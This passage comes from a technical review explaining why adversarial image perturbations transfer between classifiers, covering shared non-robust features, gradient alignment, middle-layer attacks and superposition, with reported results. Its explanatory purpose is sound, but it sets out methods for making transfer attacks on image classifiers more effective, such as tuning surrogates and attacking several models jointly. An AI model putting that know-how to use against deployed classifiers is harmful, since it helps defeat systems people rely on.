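L(f, x', t) + average of L(fᵢ, x', y)

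where L is the loss and x' the perturbed image. The first term makes f predict the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. He then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the experiment with shifted labels. All figures are percentages:

| Limit on the change, and type of perturbation | f gives the chosen label | New network gives it | Fresh classifier's accuracy, true labels | Fresh classifier's accuracy, shifted labels |
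|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value, standard | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Each pixel value, Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Total change, standard | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Total change, Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

His perturbations fooled f almost every time but rarely transferred, and a classifier trained on them learned only the shifted labels. Some adversarial perturbations are therefore specific to one network.

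Nakkiran also showed how such weaknesses can arise when the data have no fragile features. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after the network had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 changed its classification of almost every test image. When he stopped training early, the network was robust.

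Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features, only that many do, and that fixing the other weaknesses would not remove these. They also argued that Nakkiran's perturbations support their account of transfer. He had designed them not to transfer, and a new classifier learned nothing useful from them. When Engstrom and colleagues added them to the graph of the five architectures, the new point lay on the trend line.

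The reply is persuasive about transfer, since a theory of transfer doesn't have to explain perturbations that fool only one network. Two details weaken it a little. One is that the second term in Nakkiran's loss not only leaves out the new class's features but also strengthens those of the original class, which now go with a shifted label, so it teaches the wrong answer. Crawford and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using random labels as well, and the accuracy was 11.3%, close to guessing. The other concerns Engstrom and colleagues' argument that classifiers rely more on the fragile features than on the visible ones. In Nakkiran's experiment with standard perturbations and a limit on each pixel value, the fresh classifier did better on the shifted labels than on the true ones, so which features it relies on more depends on how the attacker computes the perturbations.

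Crawford and colleagues estimated what share of perturbations fool only one network. On CIFAR-10, they computed perturbations on one ResNet-50 and measured how far each one shifted the average prediction of four others, compared with the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. At a budget of 3, about 40% of the successful perturbations shifted that prediction by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 14.5% at a budget of 5 and to 0.2% at 8. If ImageNet networks behave similarly, very few perturbations are specific to one network at the budgets of 10 or more that are common in transfer experiments.

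This measure uses transfer to detect non-robust features, so by itself it can't show that such features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues therefore added a check that used only the original network. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed images and had the network classify them again. With standard perturbations, 95% of the images kept the wrong label the attacker chose. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, only 4% did, and 86% went back to the correct label. The perturbations that transfer thus behave more like real image content, which also survives a flip or a small rotation.

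### Universal perturbations teach less and transfer less

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how far universal perturbations rely on non-robust features. They repeated the experiment with random labels on ten groups of ImageNet classes, including birds, trucks and fungi. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary perturbations, which are computed separately for each image, reached 74.5% accuracy on unmodified test images. One trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

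Perturbations contained less useful information when each one had to work on more images. Accuracy fell from 57.4% for 8 images to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Park and colleagues also compared how well perturbations transferred, including only those that had succeeded on the surrogate. Universal perturbations were still less likely to make a second ResNet-18 or a VGG-16 predict the chosen label. Learning and transfer again fell together, as the second explanation predicts.

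Universal perturbations contain little of this information, yet those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues transferred well between ImageNet networks. The two results are compatible because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label, while Park and colleagues counted only changes to one particular label. Still, their transfer suggests that universal perturbations can cause many of their misclassifications in some other way, perhaps by dominating the photograph's own content.

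### When two models make the same mistake

Shared features should also affect which wrong answer the target gives. If a perturbation adds features of the class "dog" to a picture of a cat, and both models use those features, both should answer "dog". Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this on three datasets of small images in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They used only images that both models labelled correctly, and only perturbations that fooled the surrogate. When the target was also fooled, it usually gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. Across pairs of models, the correlation between the rate of identical mistakes and the overall transfer rate was above 0.99.

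Two models may also make the same mistake because some classes are easy to confuse. An attack that accepts any wrong label will tend to push a cat towards "dog", and two models could agree on that for many reasons. Waseda and colleagues' results on photographs of 100 aircraft variants fit this explanation. The two models often made the same mistake when the attack accepted any wrong label. They did so much less often when the attacker picked the wrong label at random, though still more often than the 1% of fooled cases expected by chance.

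Shared features don't explain as easily why two models misclassify the same image as different classes. This happened even when the networks had the same architecture and starting weights, and larger perturbations did not make it rarer. Waseda and colleagues suggested that one perturbation can contain features of several classes, which the two models weigh differently. To test this, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 image so that one network would classify it as one random class and a second network would classify it as another, which worked for over 90% of the images. They then trained new classifiers on the perturbed images, using either the first network's labels or the second's.

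With two ResNet-18s, the fresh classifiers reached 50 to 59% on ordinary test images whichever labels they learned from, so the same images contained usable features of two classes. When the second network was a VGG-16, a fresh VGG-16 trained on that network's labels reached 71.0%, but a fresh ResNet-18 got 10.2%, no better than guessing. Some features that one architecture learns easily may therefore be useless to another, at least when features of a second class compete with them.

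If transfer depends on features that models share, attacking several models at once should favour those features. Waseda and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-18 alone and on a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, then tested both kinds on a VGG-16. Among the images that fooled the ResNet-18, the share that the VGG-16 also classified as the attacker's chosen label rose from 9% to 28% with the joint perturbations. The joint perturbations were less effective on the ResNet-18 itself, failing on 1,988 of 5,000 images instead of 414, presumably because they relied less on weaknesses specific to that model.

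### How widely models share fragile features

The strongest version of the second explanation is that fragile features belong to the data, so any model trained on the data will find them. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that fragile features useful to a network trained on labels are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by contrastive learning. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels to give altered copies of an image similar representations. Perturbations also transferred poorly between networks trained in these different ways. These results do little to weaken the explanation for transfer between ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which all learn from labels, but they show that the training objective helps determine which patterns a network learns.

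Even among networks trained on labels, the overlap in features may be modest. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) concludes that standard networks with similar convolutional architectures do not necessarily share many features, and that perturbations computed on slightly robust surrogates transfer better. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. Perturbations can transfer without a large overlap, because they need only enough shared features to change the target's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, attributing adversarial perturbations to networks storing more features than they have dimensions.

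### Fragile features and texture

The definition of a non-robust feature does not refer to texture or shape. The fine grain of fur can be a non-robust feature, but a zebra's stripes are also a texture, and their contrast is far too strong for a small perturbation to reverse. Non-robust features do not have to be textures, either. Park and colleagues magnified universal perturbations and found faint bird heads and the outlines of cars and trucks. When they cut the patterns into patches, the patches that most often produced the chosen label were the ones in which people could best recognise the class. A head-shaped pattern is local shape, even when it is too faint to notice in a photograph.

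The texture explanation is therefore a special case of the second one, in which the fragile features that classifiers share are textures. If the texture explanation is right, a network that has stopped using texture should resist transferred perturbations. But many of the perturbations should still work if classifiers also share faint contours or other fragile cues.

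## Third explanation: aligned gradients and smooth loss surfaces

Shared features are one possible reason a perturbation fools two classifiers. The geometric explanation instead treats each model's loss as a landscape over all possible images, where height is the loss. Transfer then depends on whether a step that leads uphill for the surrogate also leads uphill for the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a formula and tested it in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

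### From the surrogate's gradient to the target's loss

The derivation limits the perturbation's Euclidean length r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the largest change to any pixel value. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the original image, and h the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image.

1. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss is roughly linear: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g.
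2. The attacker knows only h. Of all perturbations of length r, the one that raises the linearised loss of the surrogate most points along h, so δ = r·h/‖h‖.
3. Inserting this δ into the first line gives the rise in the target's loss:

rise ≈ r·(h·g)/‖h‖ = r × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two gradients, so cos θ is the gradient alignment. An attacker with access to the target could use g itself, which would make the cosine 1 and the rise r‖g‖. Gradient alignment is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's damage that a transferred attack causes.

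Limiting the change to each pixel value leads to a similar result. Suppose all entries of the target's gradient have the same size, and the signs of the two gradients agree for 55% of the pixel values. A sign perturbation computed on the surrogate then raises the target's loss through 55% of the values and lowers it through the other 45%, so the net rise is a tenth of what a direct attack would cause.

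An alignment of 0.1 is much larger than chance would typically produce. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and the target's gradient typically has a magnitude of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. Suppose a direct attack of some length would raise the target's loss by 10. Random noise of the same length would typically change the loss by about 0.026, and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it. A perturbation from a surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 would raise the loss by 1, about 39 times as much.

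Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss surface, which has no term in the formula. They defined it as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of the same data. Variability matters because most attacks take many steps and end near a peak of the surrogate's loss. If the surface is rugged, that peak may exist only because of the particular training set, and the target may have no peak there.

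### Tests on digits, malware and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested all three factors on tasks with two classes. The first task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The researchers trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and repeated the experiment ten times with different samples. They used linear classifiers, support vector machines with curved boundaries, small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each kind had a simple and a complex version. The simple version usually had stronger regularisation, a restriction during training that favours smoother functions.

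As the formula predicts, the simple versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool directly than complex versions of the same kind of model. They were also better surrogates, and both differences were statistically significant for every kind of model tested (p < 0.01). Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had more similar perturbations. Alignment also correlated with the ratio of the target's error rate under a transferred attack to its error rate under a direct one, which is what the cosine should predict. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data worked about as well.

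The second task was to detect malicious Android apps, described by 5,000 yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps but could not remove any. The main findings were the same. The experiments on pictures of faces tested only poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the input, so they provide little evidence about adversarial perturbations. In those experiments, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly, perhaps because the training sets had only 300 images.

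Random forests are a problem for the theory. Their output changes in jumps, so they have no useful gradient to align with, yet perturbations computed on most other models fooled them on the digits. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. This kind of transfer depends on how close the target's thresholds are to the pixel values of ordinary images, not on how well two gradients align.

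None of these tasks used ImageNet or had more than two classes. With two classes, two models that misclassify the same input must give it the same wrong label, but with 1,000 classes they can give it different ones.

### The gradients of ImageNet networks are nearly perpendicular

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had already measured gradient alignment on ImageNet. It compared VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets on 100 images that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two different networks' gradients ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to perturbations that line up with the weights of several models at once, but had tested this only on small images. Liu and colleagues concluded that this explanation does not hold for ImageNet networks, whose gradients they described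 as orthogonal.

The gradients are not quite orthogonal, though. Their cosines are about 4 to 16 times the typical value for a random direction in a 224 by 224 pixel image. These are averages over 100 images, and would be much closer to zero if the directions were random. By the formula, a transferred perturbation should do 1 to 4% of the damage of a direct one, so it would have to be 25 to 100 times as long to do the same damage.

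Liu and colleagues' attacks fit this roughly. They measured perturbations by the root-mean-square change in the pixel values, on the scale of 0 to 255:

| Perturbation | Root-mean-square change | Accuracy of the surrogate (%) | Accuracy of the other networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps, small | 1.2–1.6 | 0 | 84–100 |
| Many steps, large | 23–24 | 0 | 5–39 |
| One step along the gradient | 23–24 | 1–5 | 7–25 |
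| Gaussian noise | 24 | – | 67–86 |

Perturbations had to be about 15 to 19 times larger to fool most of the other networks than to fool the surrogate. This is a little less than the formula suggests, but the comparison is crude because the small perturbations may have been larger than necessary, and a deep network's loss is unlikely to stay linear over a step as long as the large ones. Low alignment thus explains why tiny perturbations rarely transfer, but the formula poorly predicts the effect of large ones.

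A defender of the geometric view can reply that the effect of a large perturbation depends on where the decision boundary lies, the surface where the predicted label changes. Liu and colleagues changed a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and mapped the region where each of five networks still gave the right label. The regions had similar outlines, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. So the other networks were sensitive to VGG-16's gradient direction even though their own gradients were almost perpendicular to it.

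Moving backwards along the gradient should make VGG-16 more confident, but it also led to the boundary sooner than moving in the random direction. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the loss being nonlinear. This nonlinearity also suggests how transfer can happen with hardly any alignment. If the target's loss curves upwards along some line, a long enough step in either direction raises it. The cosine doesn't capture this because it reflects only the slope at the starting point. However, these maps show only one photograph and one plane in a space with thousands of dimensions.

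*FlyHack* (2026) reports a more extreme case in small networks that detect motion. Half of the perturbations transferred between convolutional networks of the same size, although the average cosine between the networks' gradients was −0.08, for which the formula predicts a slight fall in the target's loss. But that fraction comes from only 24 yes-or-no outcomes, so the result is more a reason for caution about the formula than a refutation of it.

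A second possible reply is that the cosine at the original image matters only for the first step. Multi-step attacks compute a new gradient after each step, and the gradients of different models might agree better further along the path. Liu and colleagues' results don't support this for a single surrogate, since many steps transferred no better than one. They support it better for attacks on several surrogates at once. When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks together in a single step, a fifth network still labelled 19 to 23% of the images correctly, compared with only 0 to 6% after many steps with a perturbation of about the same size. Most images therefore have a region nearby where all four surrogates are wrong and the fifth network usually is too, but a single step along the combined gradient doesn't reliably reach it.

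Attacking several networks also helped when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. The target gave that label for at most 4% of images when the perturbation came from one network, but for 11 to 46% when it came from the other four. Some of these perturbations also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image classifier with a different set of labels, which gave 18% of the images a label close in meaning to the attacker's chosen label, compared with 2% when the surrogate was VGG-16 alone.

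### How many directions two models share

A low cosine matters less because an image can have many adversarial directions, as Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues showed in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used the fact that the squared cosines between a gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can therefore each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, and this many do exist if the space has enough dimensions. For α = 0.1, that is 100 directions, each of which raises the loss a tenth as much as the gradient direction would.

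To count the directions that work in practice, Tramèr and colleagues built such sets for networks trained on handwritten digits, with a limit of 5 on the Euclidean length:

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the surrogate (%) | 99 | 80 |
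| Random mixtures that fool the target (%) | 89 | 63 |

The fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer, shared more than half of the directions. The convolutional networks, which are closer to ImageNet classifiers, shared about one in seven. For a given pair of models, the number of directions also depends on how much perturbation the attacker may use. *PubDef* (2023) later looked for such a shared space on CIFAR-10 by comparing 264 perturbed versions of each of three images. It found some evidence of one, but only for perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates.

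Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. For a neural network trained on the digits, the boundary was on average 1.64 away from an image in the adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or farther. A perturbation of length 5 overshoots both. Most pairs of models also had boundaries that were close together in random directions and in the direction of an image of another class. The main exception was a support vector machine used as the surrogate, where the gap in the adversarial direction was much larger. Liu and colleagues' maps suggest, for one photograph, that an attacker who goes well past the surrogate's boundary will probably cross the target's as well, and these measurements support that for small images.

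### Smoother surrogates

Gradient alignment depends on the target, which the attacker may know nothing about, but the attacker can control how smooth the surrogate's loss surface is. One way to make it smoother is to stop training early, as in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020). On ImageNet, at a budget of about 13, perturbations from a fully trained DenseNet-121 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.1%, while perturbations from the same DenseNet-121 earlier in training reduced it to 5.3%. Most other pairs of networks showed the same pattern, but MobileNetV2 was usually a slightly worse surrogate when undertrained. Gradient alignment correlated with transfer in these experiments but did not account for all of it.

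Another way is to make the attack look for broad peaks in the surrogate's loss instead of sharp ones. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, a perturbation on a broad peak will still have high loss on the target, while one on a narrow peak may not. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found that this improves transfer but noted that the theory was missing. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) has since given a bound on how badly an attack can fail on the target. The bound also depends on how much the surrogates and the target differ on the perturbed images, so flatness alone does not guarantee transfer.

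Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, tested whether smoothness is enough. They measured it by the curvature of the loss and trained surrogates in various ways on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. These are the success rates, in per cent, of perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 for ImageNette at a budget of 8:

| Training of the surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
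|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | 42.7 |
| Label smoothing | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 58.7 | 72.8 |
| Penalty on sensitivity to pixels | 68.5 | 87.0 |
| The last two combined | 76.6 | 93.6 |

Label smoothing replaces the label "dog" with a mix such as 90% "dog" and a little of every other class. It made the loss surface smoother, yet transfer became much worse. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the surrogate's gradients aligning much less with those of the target models. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the training loss much, improved alignment. The penalty made the surface smoother still, and worked better than sharpness-aware minimisation on ImageNette but usually worse on CIFAR-10. So the smoothest surrogate is not always the best, which weakens Demontis and colleagues' advice to choose simple surrogates.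 The same trade-off may explain why slightly robust surrogates transfer better than very robust ones.

### Tuning a surrogate towards another model

If alignment and smoothness cause transfer, an attacker should be able to improve a surrogate by changing them. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, tried this on ImageNet. They trained an already trained surrogate for one more pass through the training images, bringing its predicted probabilities closer to those of a second, independently trained network, which they called the witness. They then attacked the surrogate as usual and tried the perturbations on other networks.

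With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a ResNet-18 as the witness, both geometric quantities changed in the expected direction. The average size of the surrogate's gradient fell from 0.056 to 0.032 on ordinary images, and from 0.453 to 0.171 on perturbed ones. The greatest curvature of the loss at ordinary images fell from 4.16 to 1.25. The cosine between the gradients of the surrogate and the witness rose from 0.043 to 0.096. These are the error rates of four targets, in per cent, at a budget of 4:

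| Target | Original ResNet-50 | Tuned towards ResNet-18 | Tuned towards ResNet-101 | Tuned towards ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 53 | 78 | 57 | 36 |
| VGG-19 | 43 | 68 | 47 | 33 |
| DenseNet-121 | 51 | 78 | 55 | 38 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 19 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

The benefit extended to convolutional networks that weren't used in the tuning. Further training alone can't explain it, since the same amount of tuning towards a ResNet-101 helped much less. Tuning also worked better than attacking two models at once. In a separate comparison, perturbations from the tuned ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 on 91% of the images, compared with 76% for a joint attack on the original ResNet-50 and the ResNet-18.

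The last column is harder to explain. Tuning a ResNet-50 towards a vision transformer made its perturbations transfer worse to nearly every target, and did not help even against a transformer of the same design. Tuning a transformer towards convolutional networks, however, improved transfer to both convolutional networks and transformers. Ma and colleagues suggested that convolutional networks have more difficulty imitating the features of transformers than transformers have imitating those of convolutional networks. They did not report the gradients of the ResNet-50 tuned towards a transformer, so it is unclear whether gradient alignment fell, as the geometric account would predict.

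The experiment also can't separate the effects of three changes, any of which could have improved transfer. Tuning made the loss surface smoother, aligned the gradients better, and gave the perturbations more coarse patterns and relatively less fine detail. Ma and colleagues thought the change in the perturbations meant that the tuned surrogate relied more on features that many networks share.

### Why gradients align

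For very small steps, the formula is close to a restatement of transfer, because the cosine measures whether a small change that raises one model's loss also raises another's. An attacker can use it to choose among surrogates, but it doesn't explain why the gradients of two separately trained networks agree more than they would by chance.

An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that part of the reason lies in the data. Without using any model, they computed the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, then shifted each image a fixed distance towards the other class along the line between the two averages. The shift lowered accuracy from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network was less affected and still reached 76%. The models had all learned to use the difference between the averages because it predicts the label,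 so they were all sensitive to the same direction.

In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues removed the agreement by altering two pixels near the centre so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative on its own, so a linear classifier can't use this cue, but a quadratic classifier can use it perfectly by multiplying the two values. Before the change, more than 60% of the perturbations transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but those that fooled one no longer fooled the other. So two accurate but fragile models don't necessarily share their weaknesses, even when they learn from the same images.

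The geometric account is therefore compatible with the other three. If two networks both rely on the texture of fur, small changes to that texture will affect both losses, and their gradients will partly align. Shared non-robust features have the same effect. In the earlier example with two numbers, the cosine between the weights of classifiers A and B is more than 0.999, while the cosine between those of A and C, which ignores the fragile cue, is 0.03. Similar internal representations would also align the gradients, because each network computes its gradient by working backwards through its layers.

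## Fourth explanation: models build similar internal representations

Each layer of a network turns an image into a new set of numbers, the layer's representation, and later layers work only from those numbers. The simplest form of the fourth explanation is that separately trained networks learn much the same detectors, such as those for stripes or circles, in their early and middle layers. If so, a perturbation that disrupts these detectors in the surrogate also disrupts them in the target.

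### Attacks on the middle layers

An ordinary attack tries to change the surrogate's final scores. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, targeted a middle layer instead. Their method starts from an image x' that an ordinary attack has already perturbed. If F(x) is the middle layer's representation of the original image x, the method looks for a new image x'' within the same budget that maximises

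(F(x'') − F(x)) · (F(x') − F(x))

The second bracket is the direction in which the ordinary attack moved the representation. The new image moves the representation further in that direction, under the same limit on pixel changes.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared an attack of 20 ordinary steps with one of ten ordinary steps followed by ten of the new kind, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The ordinary attack reduced a DenseNet-121's accuracy to 45.8%, and the new one reduced it to 27.7%. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 58.6% and 35.8%. The new attack was slightly weaker on the ResNet-18 itself, reducing its accuracy to 7.6% instead of 3.3%. One would expect a small loss on the surrogate and large gains on other networks if networks have more in common in their middle layers than in their final scores.

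The choice of layer mattered. In early layers, the ordinary attack's direction was a poor guide to a direction that fools several networks at once, but it became a better guide with depth. The problem in the last layers was that the surrogate's scores depend almost linearly on the representation, which Huang and colleagues argued makes its decision boundary simpler than the one most networks share. When they added three layers near the output of a ResNet-18, the attack weakened less at that depth if the added layers were nonlinear, which supports their argument.

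*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that the more a perturbation disturbs a middle layer, the better it usually transfers. Attacks of this kind are now much stronger. One of them, BFA, is designed to suppress features peculiar to the surrogate and strengthen the others. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BFA perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 succeeded on 94.1% of images against VGG-16 and 52.7% against ViT, far more than the ten-step sign method achieved. But OPS, which varies the input and doesn't target any particular layer, did better still. An attacker can therefore get excellent transfer without targeting shared detectors, although the perturbations may still disrupt them.

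### Some neurons give better perturbations than others

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined which neurons a perturbation generator disturbs when it is trained to change a whole middle layer of VGG-16. The layer has 512 neurons (the paper's term for filters). An existing generator, LTP, strongly disturbed one neuron and a handful of others, and left 424 almost unchanged. The neurons it disturbed most all responded to circular textures, and circles covered the perturbed images.

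Nakka and Alahi then trained a separate generator for each neuron on a small share of the ImageNet training images. They kept the 40 whose perturbations worked best on a DenseNet-121 and trained those fully. These are average fooling rates, in per cent, on 41 ImageNet models at a budget of 10:

| What the generator attacks in VGG-16 | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Hybrid and other designs |
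|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores, Poursaeed and colleagues' method | 59.2 | 16.0 | 27.2 |
| Final scores, Naseer and colleagues' method | 60.9 | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Whole middle layer, LTP | 71.5 | 15.5 | 35.4 |
| One neuron in that layer | 84.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |

The generator for neuron 391 was the best of the 40 on 23 of the 41 models. Nakka and Alahi concluded that different networks have similar neurons. That is plausible for convolutional networks, but they recorded only the labels the target models predicted and did not check whether any target had a counterpart to neuron 391. The evidence is weaker for transformers, where the first three figures are close to the 18% that plain noise achieved on ResNet-50. Each generator produced its own kind of texture, so the results also fit the texture explanation.

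A more direct test is to make two networks' representations less alike and see whether transfer falls. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks together with a penalty whenever their features in a hidden layer were correlated. This reduced transfer between them. This result is good evidence that similar representations matter, but the penalty may also have pushed the two networks to rely on different patterns in the images.

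### What networks do not share

If two networks had the same detectors in the same places, a perturbation added directly to a hidden layer would work in both. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, using ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights and were all about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. They optimised one perturbation to get 20 images of one class classified as another, and added it either to the pixels or to a hidden layer.

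Both the pixel perturbations and the hidden-layer perturbations fooled the networks used to compute them. The pixel ones worked about as well or slightly worse on new networks, but the hidden-layer ones barely transferred, even when the researchers optimised them on seven networks at once. The only partial exception was the first layer they tested, where some perturbations transferred moderately well.

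Gupta and colleagues explained this with two networks that give identical answers for every image, although one network's representation is a randomly rotated version of the other's. A pixel perturbation has exactly the same effect on both networks, but a perturbation made for the first network's representation points in an unrelated direction in the second's. With H hidden units, it typically has about 1/√H of its original effect there, or about 4% for the 512 numbers in a ResNet-18's last representation. Half the time, the effect also has the wrong sign.

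This result rules out the simplest version of the fourth explanation, in which networks share the same coordinates. It is still compatible with attacks like Huang and colleagues', because those attacks change the pixels, and each network then maps the change into its own coordinates. But two representations must have something in common for a pixel perturbation to fool both networks, and one possibility is the angles between their features.

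### Three features in two dimensions

In this account, a feature is anything a network represents, and each feature is a direction in the space of its hidden units' activations. Two hidden units allow only two perpendicular directions. A network that needs more features than it has hidden units can still store them if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature partly activates others.

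Suppose a network with two hidden units tracks the evidence for three classes. The directions in this example are from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*; the class names are only for illustration:

- dog: (1, 0)
- truck: (0, 1)
- bird: (0.71, 0.71)

The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions. It is 0 for dog and truck, 0.71 for dog and bird, and 0.71 for truck and bird. The network multiplies each class's direction by the evidence for that class and adds the results. It then scores each class by taking the dot product of this sum with the class's direction, and outputs the class with the highest score.

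An image with 0.8 of dog evidence and nothing else gives the hidden state (0.8, 0). The attacker then removes 0.1 of dog and adds 0.4 of truck, which gives (0.7, 0.4):

| | Dog | Truck | Bird | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reading before | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | dog |
| Evidence after | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Reading after | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | bird |

The network classifies the image as "bird", even though the image still contains more evidence for "dog" than for anything else and none for "bird". With a third hidden unit, all three directions could be perpendicular. Each reading would then equal the evidence for its class, and the network would still classify the image as "dog".

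The most efficient attack for turning a dog into a bird changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ·(v_bird − v_dog), where vᵢ is the direction for class i. This gives −0.29 for dog, 0.71 for truck and 0.29 for bird. The attack therefore mostly adds evidence for truck, which may be why many perturbations make so little sense to people.

Suppose a second network stores bird as (0.71, −0.71) and the other two classes as before. The same attack lowers its bird reading from 0.57 to 0.21, and its output is still "dog". But if the second network's arrangement were a rotation of the first's, by any angle, every overlap would be the same and the attack would work equally well. This fits Gupta and colleagues' result, since two networks can share overlaps without sharing coordinates.

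### From toy models to transfer

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first linked superposition to adversarial perturbations in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their small networks, vulnerability to these perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed, but they were hesitant to say how much superposition explains adversarial vulnerability in practice.

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate the right answer even after an attack. The input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, mostly zeros, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the list into fewer hidden units than there are classes and then computes a score for each class. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's prediction but not the correct label.

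The researchers compared the perturbations found by a multi-step gradient attack with those predicted by the formula. The average cosine between them was 0.97 for six classes in two hidden units, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten units, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units, compared with 0 for random directions. Close agreement is expected here, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the attack follows gradients. With 90 classes, an attack that estimates gradients from trial changes reached 0.79, and one that uses no gradients reached 0.55.

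Changing the amount of superposition is more informative. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together. If two features are often active at once, an overlap between them causes frequent errors, so training pushes their directions apart. If all features are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and each network settles on a different one. The researchers compared 45 pairs of networks with different random starting weights for each kind of data. The similarity figures, which are correlations between two networks' sets of overlaps, are for six classes in two hidden units:

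| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5 |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33 |
| Classes in a ring, neighbours often together | 0.92 | 98 |

Two networks that learn the same task from the same kind of data can thus share anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their weaknesses. The overlap is greatest when correlations in the data force both networks to arrange their internal representations in the same way.

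### Cause and effect

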